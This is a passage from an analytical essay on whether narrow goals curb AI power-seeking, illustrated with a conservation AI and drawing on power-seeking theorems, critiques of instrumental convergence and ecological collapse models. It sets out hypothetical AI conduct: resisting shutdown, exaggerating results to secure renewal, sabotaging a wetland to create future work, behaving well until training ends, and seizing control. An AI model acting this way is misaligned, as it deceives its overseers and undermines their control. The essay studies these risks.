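Remaining doubt is a problem for agents that maximise. A *satisficer* instead accepts any option that is good enough. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) define a satisficer as an agent that chooses at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. They prove that the power-seeking tendencies of optimal agents extend to satisficers and many other kinds of agent.

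The paper's example uses the game Pac-Man, but it works equally well for the wetland. Suppose the AI can end the year shut down, still running at the wetland, or still running somewhere else. Its goal assigns these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders.

| How the AI chooses | Orders where staying on is likelier | Orders where shutdown is likelier | Orders where they are equally likely | Average chance of staying on |
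|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Accepts any outcome worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Ignores the values and picks an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The average is the same in every row because two of the three outcomes require the AI to stay on. Making the AI less ambitious doesn't change that count. More generally, suppose staying on gives the AI access to n separate copies of the outcomes that shutdown offers. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for any starting goal, at least n times as many rearrangements of the values it assigns to outcomes favour staying on as favour shutdown.

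They trace the tendency to a property they call *retargetability*. An agent is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its goal, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Every decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of the options has this property when the larger set contains copies of the smaller one, but a rule that always picks the same action does not.

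Having more options isn't enough to meet the requirement for copies. Suppose the AI can shut down, which has a certain result, or stay on and choose between two gambles. One gamble gives a 70 per cent chance of outcome X and a 30 per cent chance of outcome Y, and the other reverses the odds. If the goal assigns the values 10, 9 and 0 to shutdown, X and Y in some order, an agent that maximises expected utility prefers shutdown in four of the six orders. Staying on offers two options, but neither is a copy of shutdown because neither has a certain result, and few results in a real wetland are certain.

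The incentive also depends on whether the AI chooses among final outcomes or immediate actions. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with five possible first moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder kills the player. An agent that chooses among final outcomes will climb down for most goals. But an agent that considers only the first move's reward will choose one of the four deadly moves for most reward functions, because there are more of them. The result about staying alive therefore doesn't carry over to a fully myopic agent, which Turner and Tadepalli say seems less concerning but also less useful.

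None of this shows that an AI with goal A would seek power. The theorem compares a goal with all its rearrangements, and goal A could be one of the exceptions. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI. They also don't yet see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent can only partly observe.

For a single goal, the more practical worry is that the satisficer chooses at random. If 1,000 plans would clear the wetland well enough and 990 of them involved taking over neighbouring land, a satisficer of this kind would almost certainly pick one of the 990, despite having no reason to prefer or avoid them. A designer could instead have the AI consider plans in order of the resources they need and take the first that is good enough. The theorem about expected utility wouldn't cover that agent, because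 its choice would also depend on the resources each plan needs. Dima and colleagues' aspiration-based agents use extra criteria for a similar reason.

Turner and Tadepalli also argue that training becomes more retargetable as it improves. DQN, an older learning algorithm, doesn't learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to its reward can make it collect treasure elsewhere. A better algorithm can find the sword a few rooms away, so rewarding the sword more than the key in the first room is enough to make it leave. They speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most reward functions. If they are right, the fact that weaker systems don't seek power is poor evidence that stronger ones won't.

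### Learned goals that outgrow the written goal

The previous arguments mostly assume that the AI pursues the goal its designers wrote. But a system trained by reward may learn a different goal that earned the same reward during training, and this can happen with every kind of narrowing.

| Written goal | Wider goal that could earn the same reward in training |
|---|---|
| Clear the plant by 30 September | Keep the wetland clear from now on |
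| Clear this wetland | Clear every wetland |
| Remove 90 per cent of the plant, when no method in training can remove more | Remove as much of the plant as possible |

If every training episode ends on 30 September, the AI never experiences October, so its rewards can't show which of the first two goals it has learned. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses InstructGPT to illustrate how learned goals can carry over to new conditions. OpenAI trained this language model to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. The ability to generalize, which makes an AI useful in new situations, could also lead it to pursue its goal past an intended limit.

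An AI may also come to value something that was only a means to its original goal. The paper describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents were rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents still collected far more than they could use. The paper adds that many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. An AI trained on thousands of narrow conservation jobs, each of which went better with a larger budget, might end up wanting large budgets, a form of power, as a final goal.

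Training also weakens this tendency. If the AI spends 5 per cent of the season storing herbicide for next year, it clears fewer weeds this year and its score falls. Designers could also continue some episodes into October and give no reward for what happens then, which would penalise any effort that the AI saved for later. These measures work only when the wider goal changes the AI's behaviour during training. They would miss an AI that planned for October only when doing so didn't lower its score, and one that understood its training well enough to behave as its trainers wanted until training ended. Evaluators have occasionally seen models reason about what will follow a training episode, but this doesn't show how often models act on such reasoning.

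Renewed tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose the landowner hires the AI for one season at a time, with a 90 per cent chance of renewing the contract after each season. The AI can then expect to work for ten seasons on average. If it values its results in all of them, its effective horizon is the same as with γ = 0.9. Spending five years tripling its capacity would then be worthwhile in principle, because 3 × 0.9⁵ is about 1.8, even though no single task lasts more than six months.

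The landowner has some protection, since an AI that neglected the weeds for five years would probably lose the contract after the first. But that gives the AI a reason to influence the renewal decision, either by working well or by exaggerating its results. If it valued clearing weeds rather than having a clear wetland, it could even leave seeds in the mud so that there would be weeds to clear next year. Scoring each season separately doesn't remove the problem if the AI has learned to care about the whole series of seasons.

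### Which limits hold up best

The four arguments threaten different kinds of narrowing.

| Argument | Limit on time | Limit on space | Limit on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick acquisition | Fails if the deadline leaves time to gain power and use it | Helps if a small site soon runs out of work | Holds if ordinary work is sure to reach the target |
| Remaining doubt | Holds after the deadline | Fails, because distant resources can make a local result more certain | Fails for a maximiser, unless extra resources carry a cost |
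| Satisficing | Holds for a fully myopic agent | Not directly tested by the theorem | May fail if the AI chooses at random among acceptable plans |
| Learned goals | May fail, because training never shows what follows the episode | May fail if the AI trains on too few places | May fail if training never allows the AI to exceed the target |

Limiting the area a goal covers is the weakest limit on its own. An AI that values only one wetland can still use resources from anywhere, and its remaining doubt about the wetland gives those resources some value. Limiting where the AI can act does more to keep it from taking them.

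Limits on an AI's goal fail more easily in theory than in practice. A small penalty for each check is enough to stop an AI from checking an easy task forever, and a better way of choosing among acceptable plans would avoid much of the problem with satisficers. Both solutions depend on the designers noticing how the AI could gain power.

Time limits hold up best against the arguments from remaining doubt and satisficing, but they are the most vulnerable to the arguments from quick acquisition and learned goals. Quick acquisition is easier to address, because designers can estimate how long it takes to gain power and restrict the AI's reach. Learned goals are harder because a designer can write a deadline into the reward function in one line, but has no equally direct way to check that the trained system's goal ends at that deadline.

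## The case that no such incentive has been shown for goals of any size

Several philosophers doubt that anyone has shown a dangerous incentive to seek power, whatever the size of the goal. They accept that power is useful, but say the published arguments don't show that an AI would therefore seek it, or would seek enough of it to threaten people. They don't claim that AI systems are safe.

### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

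Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together.

| Claim | Applied to goal D |
|---|---|
| **Goal Realization:** power would help achieve a wide range of goals | Control over land use would help keep biodiversity stable |
| **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power | The AI is likely to try to gain control over land use |
| **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity | The AI is likely to seek so much control that people could never overrule it again |

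Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things (Goal Pursuit) from the claim that those things would help them achieve their goals (Goal Realization). Thorstad replies that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow (2024) similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail.

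The step from seeking power to causing a catastrophe is even larger. Most people want to be paid, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating every competitor, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Similarly, an AI with goal D might lobby for a fishing treaty without wanting to abolish elections.

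A common reply is that developers will probably deploy misaligned AI systems, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. A catastrophe would require an AI that had far too little reluctance to disempower people, or that valued something else enough to outweigh that reluctance.

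Thorstad finds little evidence that training will produce such extremes. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave moral reasons. But GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence, because a model that can describe the right action may still not take it. Thorstad also discusses an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful and then caused deforestation in new environments. That agent was very simple, and he expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer.

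### Shutdown, Dreamland and permuted rewards

Thorstad also objects to Turner and colleagues' theorems, which might seem to avoid this dispute because they concern most reward functions and not the values of any particular AI. He first argues that they are about the wrong behaviour, resistance to shutdown. Such resistance would make an AI that was trying to disempower humanity harder to stop, but that doesn't show that an AI is likely to try. To get from resisting shutdown to disempowering humanity, Turner and colleagues rely on their conjecture about accumulating resources, but Thorstad thinks they offer too little argument for it. He adds that an agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. An AI with goal D would have that aim, and the theorems don't settle whether people would suffer if the AI pursued it.

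His next objection supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of everything available elsewhere, the theorem that favours staying on now favours Dreamland.

The small environment with two pairs of rooms shows how strong this effect could be. As before, each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises its average reward. We also assume that the agent can stay in any Dreamland state.

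| Harmless states that replace shutdown | Share of reward functions for which entering them is best |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |

If real agents behaved this way, designers could easily remedy resistance to shutdown. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that all ways of counting sheep are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. We could then infer little about whether the agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

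An AI with goal D belongs in the second group. No way of counting sheep protects a species, so having a hundred ways to count them is worth no more to this AI than having one. The same applies to its options outside Dreamland, where a million ways of arranging the office budget count as one option if they all leave the same species alive.

Thorstad's last objection is to the method of reassigning rewards to different states. He imagines assigning a value of 1 to helping an old lady cross the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would describe someone who enjoys robbery, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder would greatly increase the number of permutations that favor crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

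Goal D is likewise a goal that designers choose, not a random draw. Suppose the AI faces four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Value under goal D |
|---|---|
| Its operators shut it down and install a better system | 10 |
| It keeps running and species remain mostly stable | 8 |
| It keeps running and the coral reefs die | 2 |
| It keeps running and both reefs and rainforests die | 0 |

Goal D favours shutdown here. There are 24 ways of assigning the four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them favour staying on. But in 12 of those 18, the highest value goes to an outcome in which the reefs die. Nobody trying to build a biodiversity AI would choose such a goal. Without those 12, the assignments split evenly, with six favouring shutdown and six favouring staying on.

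Training could still produce a goal that nobody chose, as it did with the agents that hoarded keys. But then it would matter which goals training tends to produce, and a list of all permutations doesn't show that. The same objection would apply if most permutations favoured shutdown. Goal D would still favour staying on if the replacement system were worse, so that shutdown was worth only 5.

### What random desires predict

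Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans with different expected results, but that three biases appear when it has more than two options or makes a sequence of choices.

One is a bias towards leaving less to chance. If each possible outcome has an independent random value, a gamble's expected value is an average of several values, and averages vary less than single values. A plan with a certain result is therefore more likely than a gamble to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. Suppose the values follow a bell curve and the agent can choose a certain outcome or either of two 50–50 gambles, with no outcomes in common. The certain outcome is best for about 37 per cent of agents, compared with 33 per cent if there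 were no bias.

Another is a bias towards keeping one's desires. In Gallow's example, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or it can adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if all three have independent random values, keeping them is best two times out of three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

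An agent with random desires is also more likely to make choices that lead to more choices. Suppose the agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize will be its favourite only one time in ten, so most such agents will wait.

Gallow argues that none of these biases clearly leads to disempowering people. A plan to remove humanity might leave a great deal to chance, because its success would depend on how people responded. A world without people might also offer an AI fewer choices, because other agents give it decisions to make. For example, an AI that restored fisheries with the help of coastal villages would lose many possible projects if it pushed the villagers aside.

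A bias towards more choices does not always favour survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop and stay alive or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again, up to a limit of ten rounds. The agent has eleven possible plans, and ten of them involve pulling the trigger at least once, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably risk its life. Gallow also points out that one option can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number up to a billion may say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

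Gallow's first result has a weakness when applied to power-seeking, because equal odds between complete plans don't imply equal odds between first steps. Suppose an AI can set a lake to any of 21 levels if it installs a pump, but to only three of them if it doesn't. If each level is equally likely to be its favourite, there is an 18 in 21 chance that it has a reason to install the pump. Yet random desires are no more likely to favour a particular plan with the pump than a particular plan without it.

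This is Gallow's bias towards more choices, and it is strong in this example. It would be weaker if the pump were expensive or if similar levels had similar value. Gallow leaves out this similarity by assuming that values are independent, so knowing how much an AI values a 10,000-hectare forest wouldn't help us predict how much it values one of 10,001 hectares.

### Four definitions of power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and asks what a "random agent" would choose. Such an agent maximises expected utility, but its final goals are unknown, so any outcome is as likely as any other to have a given value. He compares positions by the *lotteries* an agent could bring about from each, where a lottery is a set of probabilities over outcomes.

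| A position gives more power than another if... | Wetland example | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| It offers all the other's lotteries and some more | A second sluice gate that the AI may leave shut | Is more likely to choose it than not |
| It extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction | A bigger budget that improves the odds of any project | Is certain to choose it |
| It offers all the other's lotteries and some more, once we relabel the outcomes | Two gates on the east side instead of one on the west | Is at least as likely to choose it as not |
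| It extends the other's set in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | A large budget that works best in the east instead of a small one that works best in the west | Is more likely to choose it than not |

Tarsney's results partly support the claim that survival is a convergent goal. He reasons that a surviving agent could do nothing and so get whatever it would have got by being destroyed. This idealisation can fail for an environmental AI. If the wetland's operators would install a better system only after shutting down the present one, the AI couldn't bring about that improvement by staying on and doing nothing.

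All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is true of any definition, because no complete ranking of positions can be instrumentally convergent for random agents. His proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out one outcome and make the rest equally likely. In the other, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. With ten possible outcomes, the expected values are as follows.

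| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the position where it can rule out its one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent chooses the position where it can promote its one good outcome. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we can't say which position it is more likely to choose.

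A stability goal may resemble either agent. If the goal is to avoid a mass extinction this decade, most possible futures would satisfy it. The AI would mainly want powers that help it prevent a few disasters, such as the right to block a dam or the means to fight large fires. If the goal is that no species should decline anywhere, very few futures would satisfy it, and the AI would want the power to bring about an unusual one, perhaps by reorganising farming and fishing.

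The time horizon also affects how hard a goal is to satisfy. Goal D has no end date, so small yearly risks add up and make it hard to satisfy, even if it is easy to satisfy in any one year. The goal would be easier to satisfy if it allowed for some losses and later recovery. But an AI with an easily satisfied goal could still have an incentive to seek a great deal of power, because the right to block any dam in the world is a form of worldwide control.

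Tarsney and Thorstad seem to differ on how much evidence should cause concern. Tarsney says a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad thinks the present level of international concern calls for a correspondingly strong argument.

### Trade and compromise

Even an agent that wants more resources may do better to buy them than to seize them. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI has reason to take over only if doing so is better for it than growing rich through trade, compromise and law. Conflict wastes resources and may fail. If people are weak enough to defeat easily, they also pose little threat, so the AI gains less by defeating them. Barnett notes that people with different values mostly live together without violence. He also expects many AI systems with different aims to compete, which would make it hard for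 any one of them to take over. An online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

In a simple bargaining example, an AI and a group of farmers both want land worth 100 to either side. The AI would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a conflict, in which it would lose 10 and the farmers 15, whoever won. On average, conflict would leave the AI with 80 − 10 = 70 and the farmers with 20 − 15 = 5. Both would do better under any agreement that gives the AI between 70 and 95 and the farmers the rest. Such an agreement exists whatever the AI's chance of winning, because conflict destroys 25.

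Trade gives the AI a reason to avoid conflict, but not to stop gaining power. If its chance of winning a conflict rose to 95 per cent, the least it would accept in a trade would rise from 70 to 85. A stronger AI can therefore demand better terms, and one with a long goal horizon has more years to benefit from them.

It also matters whether the goal allows for partial success. Conservation groups already pay landowners to protect habitat, and an AI with goal D could do the same. But if the goal fails when a single species dies out, an agreement that saves only four of five species has no value to the AI.

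Goldstein argues that bargaining is especially likely to break down between AI and humanity, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. If the farmers think the AI has only a 40 per cent chance of winning, they expect 60 − 15 = 45 from conflict, while the AI still expects 70. Together they want at least 115 from land worth 100, so no division satisfies both.

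The other problem he identifies is commitment, since each side may doubt that the other will keep an agreement once circumstances change. If the AI is growing stronger, people may want to shut it down before it can demand better terms. If the AI expects its operators to replace it, it may want to use its advantage while it can. When an agreement about a forest has to last for centuries, circumstances have more time to change.

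Barnett's argument depends partly on what laws and other institutions people create. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under today's law, humans and AI systems would probably face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AI systems some of the private-law rights that companies have, including the right to make contracts. Without such rights, an AI could not enforce an agreement with a landowner to leave a forest standing, so it would have less to gain from making one.

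### Arguments that start from a stated goal

Many of these objections apply to predictions about agents with unknown goals. The arguments about investment and accumulated risk don't need such predictions, because they start from a stated goal. In the earlier example, spending five years building capacity served the hundred-year wetland goal better, regardless of how many other goals would favour a different plan. *The Veto Variable* also doesn't need a distribution of possible goals, because its argument about human override starts from a goal that has to persist. It concedes, however, that this argument shows the direction of the incentive and not its strength.

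The objection about permuted rewards also doesn't apply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems, because they concern an agent with given preferences over regions. But the theorems don't establish whether the agent would gain more from taking resources than it would lose.

By themselves, these arguments establish only Goal Realization. They support Goal Pursuit if the AI cares about little else and the calculation includes all the important downsides. Even then, the result may be harmless. For example, a conservation charity that spends five years raising money to buy land is also building capacity before using it.

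Whether the incentive could become catastrophic depends on how the AI weighs its goal against people's loss of control. Suppose it values a year of stable biodiversity at 1, seizing control would add 0.1 a year, and it counts disempowering humanity as a single loss of 1,000. Without discounting, seizing control is worthwhile only if the goal lasts more than 10,000 years. With γ = 0.99, the total gain never exceeds 10. But if the AI pursues goal D without discounting, the gain eventually exceeds any fixed loss.

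A long horizon could therefore produce the extreme imbalance that Thorstad considers unlikely, even in an AI that cares a great deal about people. This happens only if the AI adds up each year's benefits to wildlife but counts the harm to people once. If it counted disempowerment as a loss of 0.2 for every year it lasted, the loss would be twice the gain over any period, and a longer horizon would give the AI no reason to seize control.

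## Whether nature can be protected through short, local tasks

Narrow goals are useful for conservation only if people can divide long-term aims into short steps they can check. The two main obstacles are that an agent with a short horizon may do best by depleting an ecosystem, and that protecting one place may move the damage to another.

### A model of an environment that can collapse

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) studied the first obstacle with a small Markov decision process in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*. The environment is either prosperous or degraded, and each year an agent puts high or low pressure on it, for example by emitting carbon at the usual rate or cutting back.

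| Environment | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | Low | The agent earns a smaller reward and the environment stays prosperous |
| Prosperous | High | The agent usually earns the full reward, but with probability δ the environment collapses and it earns nothing |
| Degraded | Low | The agent earns nothing, and the environment recovers with probability ρ |
| Degraded | High | The agent earns nothing and the environment cannot recover |

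The *cautious* policy always applies low pressure. The *risky* policy applies high pressure in prosperous conditions and low pressure after a collapse, so that the environment can recover.

Let the full reward be 1 and the smaller reward c. The model scores a policy by its average discounted reward per year. Starting from a prosperous environment, the cautious policy is worth c and the risky policy is worth

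(1 − δ)(1 − γ + ργ) / (1 − γ + δγ + ργ).

Barfuss and colleagues judge the policies by three standards.

- **Economic optimisation.** No other policy has a higher value.
- **Sustainability.** Every state the agent ends up visiting has at least a minimum value, which people choose as enough to meet their needs.
- **Safe operating space.** Every state the agent ends up visiting is prosperous.

Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting another. In the examples below, the yearly chance of collapse under high pressure is 2 per cent and c is 0.5, so caution halves the reward.

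| Yearly chance of recovery | γ | Minimum acceptable value | Optimal policy | Sustainable? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.3 | Risky | No | No |
| None | 0.99 | 0.3 | Cautious | Yes | Yes |
| None | 0.99 | 0.7 | Cautious | No | Yes |
| 20% | 1 | 0.3 | Risky | Yes | No |

At γ = 0.95, the risky policy is worth 0.71, even though it will eventually leave the environment permanently degraded. When the minimum is 0.7, the cautious policy keeps the environment intact but doesn't provide enough for people to live on. At γ = 1, the agent weights every year equally but still takes the risk, because the environment recovers quickly and is degraded for only about one year in eleven. The standards can therefore conflict even without discounting.

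Barfuss and colleagues also varied all the model's parameters from 0 to 1. In about 45 per cent of cases, the policy either met all three standards or failed all three. In the remaining cases, the policy was most often optimal but neither sustainable nor safe.

They then made rough estimates for three real systems, with γ between 0.95 and 0.99.

| System | Typical time to collapse | Typical time to recover | What economic optimisation recommends |
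|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 30 to 50 years | Thousands of years | Caution if collapse takes about 20 years, probably risk if it takes 50 or more |
| Fisheries | 20 years | 50 years | Unclear |
| Farmland | 100 years | 300 years | Very probably risk |

These estimates are illustrative. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that treating the climate as a single system with one threshold is a huge simplification.

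### The horizon that caution requires

If the environment can't recover, the formula for the risky policy implies that caution is better when

effective horizon > N × (1 − c)/c,

where N is the average number of years before high pressure causes a collapse.

| Average time to collapse | Caution earns 30% of the full reward | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 47 years | 20 years | 9 years |
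| 50 years | 117 years | 50 years | 21 years |
| 100 years | 233 years | 100 years | 43 years |

The slower the collapse, the further ahead the agent has to look before caution becomes worthwhile. A designer who wants an AI to choose caution for itself therefore has an ecological reason to give it a high γ. With a 50-year collapse time and c = 0.5, γ has to exceed 0.98.

That setting also lengthens the horizon over which the AI can benefit from power. At γ = 0.98, spending five years tripling its capacity before starting work is worth about 2.7 times as much as starting immediately. The patience the AI needs to protect the climate therefore also gives it more reason to accumulate resources and avoid shutdown.

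However, an AI doesn't have to be patient to be cautious. In the model, the cautious policy is safe at every γ, so people could forbid high pressure or penalize the AI for using it. A fully myopic AI has an expected reward of 0.98 from a year of high pressure and 0.5 from a year of low pressure, so any penalty above 0.48 makes it cautious. Myopic training with human approval relies on a similar idea. Barfuss and colleagues suggest looking for the policy with the highest economic value among those that are safe and sustainable.

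Someone with a long horizon still has to set the limit or the charge and know which actions put high pressure on the environment. Those actions are obvious in the model but often not in a real fishery.

### Damage that arrives late

Checking the environment once a year is a poor substitute for such a limit. If high pressure carries a 2 per cent yearly risk of collapse, an AI that applies it for a single year has a 98 per cent chance of passing the check. But if a different AI takes the same risk each year, the chance of a collapse within 50 years is 64 per cent. At the yearly check, nearly all of these AIs would appear to have done better than a cautious AI.

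Other damage is certain but slow. Suppose phosphorus from farms builds up in a lake's mud by 2 units a year, and algae take over once the total reaches 100. If the total is now 60, the lake will meet a yearly target for clear water for almost 20 years and then fail it. By then, the phosphorus will be hard to remove.

Small effects can also add up across places. *Towards a global sustainable development agenda built on social–ecological resilience* (Scown, Craig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dams on the Mekong. A few dams on tributaries may have little effect on the sediment flowing through the whole basin, but many dams together have a large effect. The Mekong delta, mostly in Vietnam, is now at risk of drowning because it receives less sediment and because groundwater pumping is making the land sink. An AI that assessed each dam separately could approve all of them without finding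 a serious problem with any.

Existing targets often miss these effects. Scown and colleagues compared the 169 targets of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals with 43 factors that affect how well linked human and natural systems withstand disturbance. Thirteen of the factors, including indicators of ecosystem feedbacks, were not covered by any target.

### Damage that moves elsewhere

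Conservationists call it *leakage* when harmful activity moves from a protected place to an unprotected one. Balmford, Ball and colleagues explain in *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak* that loggers or farmers may move to another site. Protection may also reduce the supply of timber or food, which raises prices and encourages other producers to expand, sometimes years later and in another country.

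In one case, the US government protected old-growth forests in the Pacific Northwest. This cut the region's annual timber harvest by about 2.1 billion board-feet but led to an increase of 1.7 billion elsewhere in North America. An AI responsible only for the Pacific Northwest could have reported the whole 2.1 billion as a success, although the continent's harvest fell by only 0.4 billion.

*Measuring the deforestation that did not happen* provides a more recent estimate for 28 countries that account for 87 per cent of global deforestation. It simulates how much forest people would have cleared if only agricultural profits had influenced them. People actually cleared less, but the study estimates that leakage offset 43 per cent of the reductions. This figure relies on correlations between reductions in some countries and extra clearing in others, which could partly have other causes.

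Leakage can make local success harmful overall. Balmford and colleagues compare two hypothetical projects that each restore 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature. In Brazil, where the land had produced soya, the benefits to local species would probably exceed the losses elsewhere. In the UK, replacements for the lost crops would mostly come from countries with more biodiversity, where the losses would probably be much greater than the UK's gains. An AI with a narrow goal of restoring British farmland would have no reason to prefer the Brazilian project.

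Other evidence suggests that displacement close to protected areas is uncommon. SPREP, the Pacific islands' regional environment programme, cites a worldwide review of studies of protected areas and the land around them, in which fewer than 12 per cent showed evidence of displacement and 54 per cent found less deforestation nearby. In the Gran Chaco, a large area of dry woodland in South America, researchers at Humboldt University of Berlin (2025) found that only one in three protected areas effectively reduced woodland loss, but most of those also reduced it in their surroundings.

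These results are compatible with large-scale leakage, because studies of neighbouring land can't detect an increase in logging on another continent. Mongabay's *Protected areas keep adjacent lands safe but face losing their own protection* (2021) describes a study of 91 protected areas in Brazil, which found that they mostly prevented clearing nearby. However, one of the researchers suggested that the network may have pushed much of the clearing in a different direction. A local AI could therefore check its surroundings, find no extra damage and still miss most of the leakage.

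### How people already divide long aims

Governments already break long environmental aims into shorter ones. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 divides the path to a 2050 emissions target into five-year carbon budgets, each a legal limit on the country's total emissions over the period. The government must set each budget about 12 years before it begins. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level and reports to Parliament on progress every year. If emissions exceed a budget, the government can borrow up to 1 per cent of the next one.

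The UK met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, although the recession after the 2008 financial crisis made this easier. Emissions suit this approach because the warming from carbon dioxide depends mainly on the total emitted, so it matters little when within a budget period a tonne is emitted. Because limits are set years ahead, the ministers who set one rarely have to meet it. The budgets count emissions within the UK but not those from making imported goods, so moving a steelworks abroad can look like a reduction.

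The order of the budgets matters more if the climate is close to a tipping point. Fang and colleagues describe a simplified model in which temporarily exceeding warming limits raised the risk of tipping by up to 72 per cent, even if temperatures later fell. A strict later budget might therefore not undo the damage from a lax earlier one.

The Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which almost 200 countries agreed in 2022, has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. The best-known target is to conserve at least 30 per cent of the world's land and sea. This target is easy to divide among countries, but area only partly measures what the framework is meant to achieve. Balmford and colleagues point out that the framework's goals and targets do not mention leakage.

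Kallio and Rannestad modelled similar European targets in *Potential impacts of the EU's biodiversity strategy*. They projected that protecting 30 per cent of the land in the EU and Norway would reduce wood harvests there by 25 million cubic metres in 2035, and that extra logging elsewhere would replace two thirds of the lost harvest. Many of the countries expected to log more have weaker forest governance or protect threatened species less well.

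Earlier experience also shows that land can be designated as protected without being adequately protected. Mongabay's *Only 6.5% of global forests are adequately protected, study finds* (2021) reports that countries had designated 15.7 per cent of the world's forests as protected, more than twice the share with adequate protection. The Daily Climate's *Biodiversity in protected areas is shrinking faster than in unprotected regions* quotes Emma Woods of London's Natural History Museum as saying that designating more areas will not automatically improve the outcome for nature.

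Brazil's yearly measure of Amazon clearing, calculated by its space research institute, INPE, is a more encouraging example. In the year to July 2026, people cleared 3,335 square kilometres, 42 per cent less than the year before and the lowest figure on record, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls 42% to a record low* (2026). Forest clearing is a better yearly indicator than protected area because it measures damage directly.

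### Giving the AI one bounded task at a time

With the same approach, people could keep the long-term goal while an AI does the work in short tasks. For a wetland or a lake, it might work like this.

1. People choose the long-term aim and the limits that nobody should cross.
2. They turn slow changes into indicators that they can measure within a season.
3. They give the AI a task with an end date, a budget and access to only the equipment it needs.
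4. When the task ends, people who did not set it check the results, including effects outside the site. The AI's score for that task is then final.
5. People use the results to choose the next task, and they may give it to a different system.

A slow variable, such as the lake's phosphorus, can be turned into a near-term indicator. Phosphorus can rise by 40 units before algae take over, so keeping the lake clear for a century means keeping the average rise below 0.4 units a year. People can give the AI a lower yearly limit to leave a margin for error. An AI working for one season then doesn't have to care about the lake in a hundred years, because the people who set the limit have already taken that into account.

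Some tipping points also give warning signs. Fang and colleagues explain that a system approaching certain thresholds recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely, and the fluctuations become larger. If a is the correlation between one measurement and the next, and σ² is the variance of the random disturbances, the variance of the measurements is

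σ²/(1 − a²).

When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. People could treat such a rise as a reason to tighten the AI's limits. Rewarding the AI for keeping the variance low would be risky, though, because it might learn to smooth out the fluctuations without making the ecosystem healthier. For example, it could release farmed fish whenever the wild stock dipped.

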